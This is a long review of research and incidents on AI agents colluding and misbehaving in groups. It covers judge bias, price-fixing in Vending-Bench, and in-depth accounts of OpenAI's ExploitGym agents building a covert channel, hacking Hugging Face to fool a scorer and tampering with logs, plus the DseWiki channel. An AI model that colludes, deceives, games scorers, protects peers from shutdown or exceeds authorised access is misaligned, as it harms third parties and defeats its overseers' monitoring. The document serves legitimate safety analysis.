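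Similarity distorts the marks that models give one another as well. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5.

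Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI judges will become less independent as people rely on them more.

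This bias can arise without any loyalty between models, because a judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge and so approves wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. Choosing a judge from another company may not remove the bias, since *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared errors across model families and linked them to judges approving too many answers.

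### Honest error and deliberate collusion

These correlations come from questions that the models were apparently trying to answer correctly. Two checkers could make unrelated errors on such questions and still both deliberately conceal a particular flaw. Models can also share a misconception about Colombian law without having coordinated. A low correlation is therefore good evidence that a second checker will catch honest mistakes, but little evidence of whether it would report misconduct.

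Debate is supposed to give each side a reason to expose the other. This would prevent collusion if the debaters cared more about winning than about any aim they shared, and most of the experiments assumed that they did. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this assumption. They prompted their model to behave in a misaligned way, and training still raised its accuracy, more so with debate than without. But an aim that a model has acquired by itself and conceals may be harder to train away than an instruction in a prompt. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also argues that debaters can use an honest debate for other purposes, following the rules while disclosing information they should not.

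Some evidence suggests that AI judges do not always report what they find. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that leading models asked to assess or shut down other models sometimes protected those models without being told to. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect but found it about as strong when the colleague at risk was a human employee, so the models do not seem to favour other AIs in particular. Both studies measured one model's leniency towards another and did not test arrangements from which both models would gain.

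## Experiments on competitive pressure and on how behaviour spreads between agents

Most laboratory studies test AI models as their developers released them. Competition could change the models, because developers train on what succeeds and customers keep the agents that earn the most. Hendrycks expects this to favour deception. A few experiments have put agents under competitive pressure, and others have examined how agents affect one another's behaviour when they work together.

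### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. In the sales version, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. In the election version, the models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and in the social media version, they wrote posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

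Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of the time.

| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
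| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as misaligned, became more common in both models' campaign statements.

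The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The base rates are also low, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o found exactly the same rate of deception before and after training in two of its three checks of the pitches.

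Deception can't explain most of the success either. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. The same calculation for Qwen on social media gives at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. A company that discarded the deceptive messages could probably have kept most of the gain.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not compare them with the product description. Real customers can read reviews and return goods, and El and Zou accept that this might reduce the effect. They found that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. When they replaced the audience's life stories with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did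 not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen pitches. Some of the drift might therefore come from training a model on its own writing rather than from the audience's preferences.

Developers can refuse to support some of this training. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

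### Running a business against rivals

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests what agents do in a longer contest. According to TechFeed, the agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know their rivals are AI systems, but not which models. In the single-player version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to buy stock, set prices and deal with customers. The agent is scored only on its final bank balance, and its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

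In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists similar conduct by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including lying about paying refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared.

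Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and it threatened rivals with price wars. In one run it wondered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% anyway. When it turned down a dishonest plan, it seemed to do so for fear of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers.

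The change in training may have been costly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives the final balances in the single-player version:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid honest ones roughly twice as much. A model can be honest without making either mistake. Andon Labs suspects that much of the loss at maximum effort had a different cause, since the model reasoned at such length that it had to keep compressing its memory. The 27% fall is therefore a better, though still rough, guide to the effect of the missing training. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review on LessWrong, also attributes the model's weaker performance in adversarial situations to the missing training.

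Later models misbehaved again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

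Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls the model the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit of its behaviour. Both findings can be right, because a model can treat its own user well and still cheat that user's competitors, particularly when the user has asked for as much profit as possible. An audit that rarely puts models into competition could miss such cheating.

The Opus 4.8 episode shows that developers' choices affect the behaviour, but not that developers can reliably remove it. If Anthropic also left the training suspected of causing the misconduct out of Fable 5 and Opus 5, something else must have brought the misconduct back. If it restored the training, it may have decided that a model so easy to swindle was not good enough. In either case, a developer whose careful model loses money has a reason to change how it trains its models.

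It is less clear that rivalry caused the misconduct. A seller can profit from lying to suppliers or withholding refunds even without competitors. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers could run the same model alone and in the Arena and compare how often it lies. The least scrupulous agent also did not always earn the most. In one July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

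### The same model alone and in an organisation

Agents in the same organisation share a goal, so one might expect them to correct each other's lapses. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this by giving 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team running the same model. Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a business plan, in situations modelled on cases where US federal agencies had penalised companies. The other two asked a software team to build a system whose business goal conflicted with people's interests:

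- a news recommender that had to maximise views, when false articles attracted more of them;
- a treatment policy for intensive care that had to keep costs down, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one and some patients had sepsis.

Shen and colleagues scored the consultancy's plans for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how many false articles the system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's.

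| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the organisations got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically in all three settings. One consultancy task came from a bank that earned most from poorer customers who kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to help exploit these customers and proposed products that would improve their finances. An organisation instead recommended targeting areas where households earned less than $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

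Refusals explain only part of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal could earn a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, about 78% of the difference remained. People who rated 74 of the plans also judged the organisations' plans less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents' plans.

The records suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and agents projecting revenue or searching the web seldom considered who might be harmed. Second, agents that did object often had no effect, because colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a reviewer that had itself written a more balanced program approved a plan that maximised misinformation.

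The form of the organisation made little difference across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, but which agents were in it mattered more. Adding even a few agents instructed to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score without a proportionate gain for the business.

The gap between single agents and organisations also depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, though some organisations still produced very unethical plans. In the news task, the single agent and the organisation improved by the same amount, so the gap did not change. GPT-4.1 showed little difference in most scenarios because it scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the study to argue that alignment does not generally carry over from individuals to groups. The Opus 4.5 results fit that conclusion,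 but they also suggest that training can make alignment carry over in some tasks.

The software tasks are limited because their goals conflict, so a team that is better at its assigned job will tend to score worse on ethics. Some of the gap may therefore reflect greater skill at pursuing a badly chosen goal rather than a loss of scruples. The result for patients is the same either way, but the remedy might be to give the team a better goal instead of reorganising it.

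### Misconduct that passes from agent to agent

An agent might also become misaligned because of what other agents write to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spread this way is easy to mitigate for now. However, experimenters have to guess which ideas would spread, whereas the ideas circulating in a real population are those that have already spread successfully.

Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied messages that influence other agents through subliminal associations instead of open persuasion. Anderson expects this kind of transmission to be far more difficult to filter or monitor, because it is much harder to specify what a filter should look for when the wording seems harmless than when a message urges agents to cheat. The two studies are compatible, since a defence that works against open persuasion may do nothing against hidden associations.

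Some tests of single models are also relevant. In 346 scenarios run by Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, reviewers found only one clear case in which Opus 4.8 did something seriously concerning that involved AI safety measures. According to Anthropic, the model was following another AI system's instructions rather than acting on its own initiative. In a separate test, the institute placed models partway through a task in which, according to the record, they had already begun to undermine safety research. Opus 4.8 continued to undermine it 1% of the time, Opus 4.7 never did, and Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. The record attributed the earlier steps to the model itself, but an agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work would be in a similar position.

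Low rates like these are reassuring for small groups, but a behaviour could spread through a large group at the same rates. Suppose a misaligned agent reaches 20 others before someone corrects it, and each has a 4% chance of adopting its behaviour. It then converts 0.8 agents on average, and the behaviour dies out after about five agents in total. At 6% it converts 1.2, and the behaviour can keep spreading. If the agent could instead write to a database that 999 others read, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough for the behaviour to keep spreading.

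### How much of the selection argument the experiments test

Each experiment supplied some of the three conditions that Hendrycks's argument needs and left out others.

| Experiment | Do agents or messages differ? | Do later ones resemble the winners? | Does misconduct help them win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Yes, each model writes two versions | Yes, by design: the model trains on the winner | Perhaps, but it explains little of the gain |
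| Vending-Bench Arena | Yes, different models compete | No, nobody trains on the results | Not consistently |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, agents have different roles | No | Often, for plans within an organisation |

El and Zou come closest to the full process, but they built the selection into the experiment and ran only one round of training. Their results can show which messages an audience rewards, but they can't show whether real companies would train their models this way.

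Shen and colleagues found a form of selection that they had not designed. Agents chose whom to write to, and those that raised objections dropped out of the conversation, so the final plan reflected the views of the agents that remained. This selection happened within a single project and did not require any agent to reproduce.

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.8 worked in the opposite direction. The company removed training that had apparently encouraged misconduct and released a model that earned less in the simulation. Developers can therefore select against a profitable fault once they notice it. A fuller test would let buyers choose between agents over many generations, with some chance of discovering lies, and let developers retrain agents caught lying. Researchers could then vary the chance of discovery to find how high it must be for honest agents to earn more.

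## Reports of agents coordinating in live systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could communicate, and nobody outside the laboratory stood to lose anything. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which every agent was supposed to work alone. More than a thousand of them found one another, and hundreds joined an attack that broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

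Two accounts of the attack appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its own investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

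### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can break into software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof of success. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that this makes 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

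On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough compute to work for days. The next evening, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

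Most of the attackers were looking for information about how they would be scored rather than for answers. Within hours, agents on the channel had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the work. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check how they had got the flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data held by Hugging Face, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution or records of other agents' attempts.

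OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026), a security researcher at Microsoft, compares the agents to people who improvise new ways of communicating after a disaster. Simon argues that coordinating well, having accurate beliefs and staying within authorised limits are separate matters. These agents were organised enough to break into a company, but they did it because of a false belief that they kept passing on to newcomers.

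### How the agents organised themselves

Early messages were mostly questions and requests for help. Larger projects soon formed, in which some agents looked for security flaws, some maintained shared tools and others assigned work. Agents also offered their expertise in exchange for help.

About ten hours after the channel opened, an agent arrived that had the same task as the channel's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became the main coordinator of the effort to fool the scorer. It issued about 10% of all assignments on the channel while it was active. Agents often delegated parts of the work it assigned them, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments traceable to it. But it did not command every agent. Others led the attack on Hugging Face, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest when the attack turned up nothing it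 could use.

Agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing one another's actions. In one team, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering. A teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over the file, and the missing agent thanked the teammate when it returned. The rules did not always work well. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan, and others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages so others could check who sent them.

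Some agents also risked their own tasks to get information for the group. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash its run, and it never reported back. Others then warned against repeating the experiment. Another agent hesitated to take such a risk because it had a very large budget left. Its peers urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

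That reasoning makes the sacrifices look less selfless. Many volunteers had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and recruiters looked for agents in that position. One agent that still hoped to pass cancelled its own experiment because it thought the risk was too high.

Even so, the agents in this incident freely shared discoveries when they had nothing to gain, although OpenAI meant them to work alone. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 withheld information from teammates despite instructions to cooperate. Willingness to cooperate therefore seems to vary a great deal with the model and the situation.

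### Why so many joined and nobody raised the alarm

As the attack grew, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel joined in. Participation had been about 20% and rose rapidly after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of the test, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent explained its decision: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had doubts about harming a real company until a fellow agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give any.

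A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another that kept taking part but avoided actions that might disrupt Hugging Face's service. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away" from the group. In one case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

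None of the agents is known to have alerted a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some agents raised their concerns on the channel, as if the group were the proper authority.

This matters for Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile when a single defector can expose it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance of raising the alarm was far below 1%, or the agents tended to make the same choice. However, OpenAI had not given them an obvious way to report problems, so the incident does not show whether they would have used one.

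### How the attack ended

Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had run programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

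Agents then turned to OpenAI's own internal systems and continued until July 19, when a security alert led staff to investigate. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public, and on July 21 it disclosed its involvement.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were communicating in this way. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
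- On July 5 and 6, after an outage, engineers repaired and rebuilt the affected system. This erased the agents' messages, but the people leading the response did not understand what the agents had been using it for.

The agents had a new channel within two days of the tests resuming. Its founder seems to have reinvented the idea without knowing of any earlier channel, although Anderson takes the episode as a sign that the most persistent swarms survive disruption. OpenAI believes that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication, so the model may have kept the habit after the original group was gone. If so, breaking up a group will achieve little while developers keep using the same model.

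### Rival explanations

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. Other possible causes include the absence of monitoring and training that taught agents to cooperate.

There is strong evidence linking impossible tasks to use of the channel. The 198 unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to take part. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly among them, more than 4,000 had an unsolved task, and most of those never joined the channel. An impossible task can explain why an agent looked for a way to cheat, but not why it broke into another company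 instead of giving up.

Training may explain why the agents cooperated. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to unofficial channels. In a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level but serious cases rose sharply. The agents may also have taken messages from their peers as instructions, but this would explain only part of the cooperation, since just 25 of the 100 joiners in the classified sample cited an assignment or a division of labour.

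OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in a test it designed afterwards, could fall more than 100-fold when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Missing safeguards help explain why the agents got so far, but better monitoring alone might not have been enough, since staff had overlooked the significance of earlier alerts.

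The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the agents that reached the channel were not a random sample. Most had a task they could not pass, were already looking for a way to cheat, and had found a forbidden way to communicate. If there were 20,000 agents in total, only 6% reached the channel and 3.5% joined the attack. With more agents, these percentages would be lower.

The high rate of joining also does not prove that peer pressure caused it. Nearly all the attackers were copies of the same model in almost the same situation, so they might have made the same choice without seeing the others. The transcripts show influence in individual cases, such as the agent that received a go-ahead. Researchers could measure this influence across the group by running the same agents again with no channel, or with one on which most of their peers refused.

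The explanations are compatible. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, training may have taught them to seek each other's help, and the lack of monitoring gave them time. Wijk and colleagues also believe that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. It gave Wijk and colleagues seven questions and a limited period, and almost all the data they reviewed came from July 7 to 13. They could not run the research model themselves, and they did not examine OpenAI's response, the later attack on its own systems or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis.

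Their account changed considerably as they got more data. At the end of their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI gave them a much larger set on their third visit. To check whether it was complete, they sampled 100 messages at random and linked 99 to agents or scripts in the set.

They could not read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading and made mistakes they did not notice for some time. They warn that the model may have made the agents look more coordinated or better intentioned than they were, and they cannot rule out deliberate deception. This is a practical example of the bias Goel and colleagues measured, in which AI judges favor models similar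 to themselves.

Agents also tampered with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, and all the alterations appear to have been small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

Outside critics questioned the investigation's independence. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the investigation to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, co-author of *ARCHES*, said that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access and so have reason not to push too hard. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this concern. They say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their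 judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

The LessWrong review *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic".

People who accept the same facts still disagree about how serious the incident was. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. Cotra had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, not a group of 1,200. One reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the systems may just have been trying very hard to complete their task and found communication and concealment useful. The agents' modest goal fits that interpretation, which is still not very reassuring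 because hundreds of them were willing to break into a company just to pass a test.

The 50% figure is an impression rather than a measurement. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. To take over a company, they would have to avoid discovery for much longer. But Cotra points out that a future group focused on deceiving people might leave less evidence for investigators.

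### The German wiki

In September 2026, Von Arx and colleagues, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective, revealed another case. For about two months, OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone could edit, to share answers to their tasks and advice on cheating and avoiding detection. The agents were doing timed research on the web and were only supposed to read pages.

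According to TechSpot, the researchers' published dataset lists 14,666 edits under 3,103 names between May 11 and July 2, or about 277 edits a day. Simon says the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. He gives higher totals for the recent activity, about 17,000 edits and more than 3,700 names. The number of names may differ from the number of agents, because agents chose their own names and could use several.

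When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, agents found a way to continue the exchange. The exchange stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that staff had noticed and intervened. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI agents had reached 12 more websites, with activity before and after the period the researchers first identified.

The wiki provides a different kind of evidence from the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders could study the agents' messages without OpenAI's permission, but they could not see the agents' private reasoning or instructions, or tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test. Wijk and colleagues saw the private reasoning, but only under OpenAI's terms.

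The wiki case weakens OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident as an outlier. The wiki agents were assigned web research rather than breaking into software, but they also found an unofficial channel and used it to cheat. As far as is known, they did not go on to attack another company, so the two cases are better evidence that agents improvise ways to communicate than that they carry out large-scale attacks.

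Simon cautions that these are not independent replications, because both involved OpenAI agents with a shared development background. The dates also suggest a possible common cause, since the wiki activity began on May 11 and agents in an OpenAI training run left their first note for one another on May 12. Similar training might have produced the habit in both groups, though nobody has established this.

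The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that agents will find more ways to communicate as they become more capable. This is plausible because agents need some skill to find a channel and use it to organise themselves. But two cases from the same developer in the same few months cannot establish a trend.

### Groups that kept to their task

Other large groups of agents have done what people asked. The team of agents Anthropic used to reproduce the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was almost as large as the group on OpenAI's forbidden channel, but worked in very different circumstances.

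| | OpenAI's ExploitGym agents | Anthropic's proof-writing team |
|---|---|---|
| Was the task possible? | Often not | Yes, an earlier team had done it |
| Were agents allowed to communicate? | No | Yes, through a shared database |
| What oversight was there during the work? | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | A classifier checked every command and file edit, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions |
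| How did agents expect to succeed? | By satisfying a scorer that they misunderstood | By writing a proof that a computer could check |

The proof-writing agents had less reason to cheat, and fewer chances, than the agents in OpenAI's test. Their success shows that a large group can keep to its task under close supervision. It does not show which of these conditions mattered most, because the two cases differed in all of them and also used different models. Anthropic could learn more by giving a similar team a statement it cannot prove and observing whether the agents stop, ask for help or look for a way around the checks.

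Import AI reports that a group of Google DeepMind agents began "cheating and counter-cheating" when given mathematical problems to solve. The agents were supposed to be working on the same job, so an authorised team can misbehave too. Working on mathematics does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

In Project Deal, another Anthropic trial, Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of the company's employees. This resembles everyday commerce more closely than the proof does, because the agents served different people whose interests could conflict. The agents' job was also to negotiate with one another, so they didn't need an unofficial channel. But everyone they represented worked for the same company, so the trial is weak evidence about how agents would behave on behalf of rival firms or governments.

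### Why these cases give no rates

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. Drexler's safeguards include limiting communication between agents. OpenAI's failed attempt to keep its agents apart shows that a developer cannot always do this just by giving them no way to talk. Case reports can also reveal behaviour that few researchers would have thought to test, such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own runs.

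To estimate how often such incidents happen, researchers would also need to know how many there have been and how many groups of agents could have had one, and outsiders know neither number. Hugging Face noticed the break-in because agents were inside its systems, and the wiki's messages remained publicly visible. Outsiders might never learn of a group that exchanged messages on a company's internal network and harmed nobody outside it. Successful teams of agents are also easy to miss, because few people write reports about routine work.

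Even a rough estimate of the rate would therefore be little more than a guess. Suppose two incidents are public. If half of all incidents become public, there have been four, but if only one in 20 does, there have been 40. Developers might have run large groups of agents a thousand times or a million times. The rate could then be anywhere from 4 incidents per million runs to 4 per 100, a 10,000-fold range.

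Developers could provide much better evidence from their own records. OpenAI has already calculated how often its agents used the message board at different levels of reasoning effort, and how unauthorised communication changed during a training run. It could also publish how many agents it examined, how many communicated without permission and how many went on to cause harm, with separate figures for agents given impossible tasks.

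Outsiders now rely largely on what companies choose to disclose about incidents like these. According to Nolan, US law does not require companies to report them, while the EU's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful models 15 days to report serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki activity similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. It promised a new framework for reporting such incidents. Nobody can work out how common a known problem is unless developers report repeat cases, though a company may see little point in announcing them.

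## Proposed safeguards for groups of agents and the support for them

Developers publish little about how often groups of agents misbehave, so governments rely partly on expert judgement to decide which precautions to take. Experts can help set priorities, but they know of the same few incidents and experiments as everyone else, so their opinions are weak evidence of how likely a danger is.

### What expert assessments say

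*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), backed by more than 30 countries, assesses the risks of general-purpose AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, summarises that report as saying that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent fails and that interactions between agents create further risks.

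In May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They concluded that developers do not yet train agents to deal with competing or hostile agents, and that failures between agents are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The first conclusion is too broad, since Anthropic had trained some Claude models to resist hostile agents.

The Singapore group mainly called for research, while Reid and colleagues asked who could apply each safeguard. A company that runs every agent in a system can apply most of the safeguards itself. If several companies' agents interact, the companies need shared rules. On the open internet, no authority can make strangers' agents identify themselves or stop. Reid and colleagues left people's gradual loss of influence outside their scope, whereas the Singapore group gave it as a reason to redesign institutions.

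They agree that interacting agents pose extra risks, but their findings are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and sat on the Singapore steering committee, and both of the other groups drew on that report. Much of the Australian analysis also concerns the future. The companies consulted for it seldom connected agents on purpose, except in programming.

The closest thing to a survey on this question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its category "risks from multi-agent interactions" covered incentives that lead to conflict or collusion, and structures that create cascading failures, selection pressures, security weaknesses, or a lack of shared information and trust. One expert expected people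 to lose track of millions of agents. Another comment described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves. A score for such a broad category can help rank it against other risks, but governments can't use it to decide whether to worry more about collusion or cascading failures.

### Testing agents in groups

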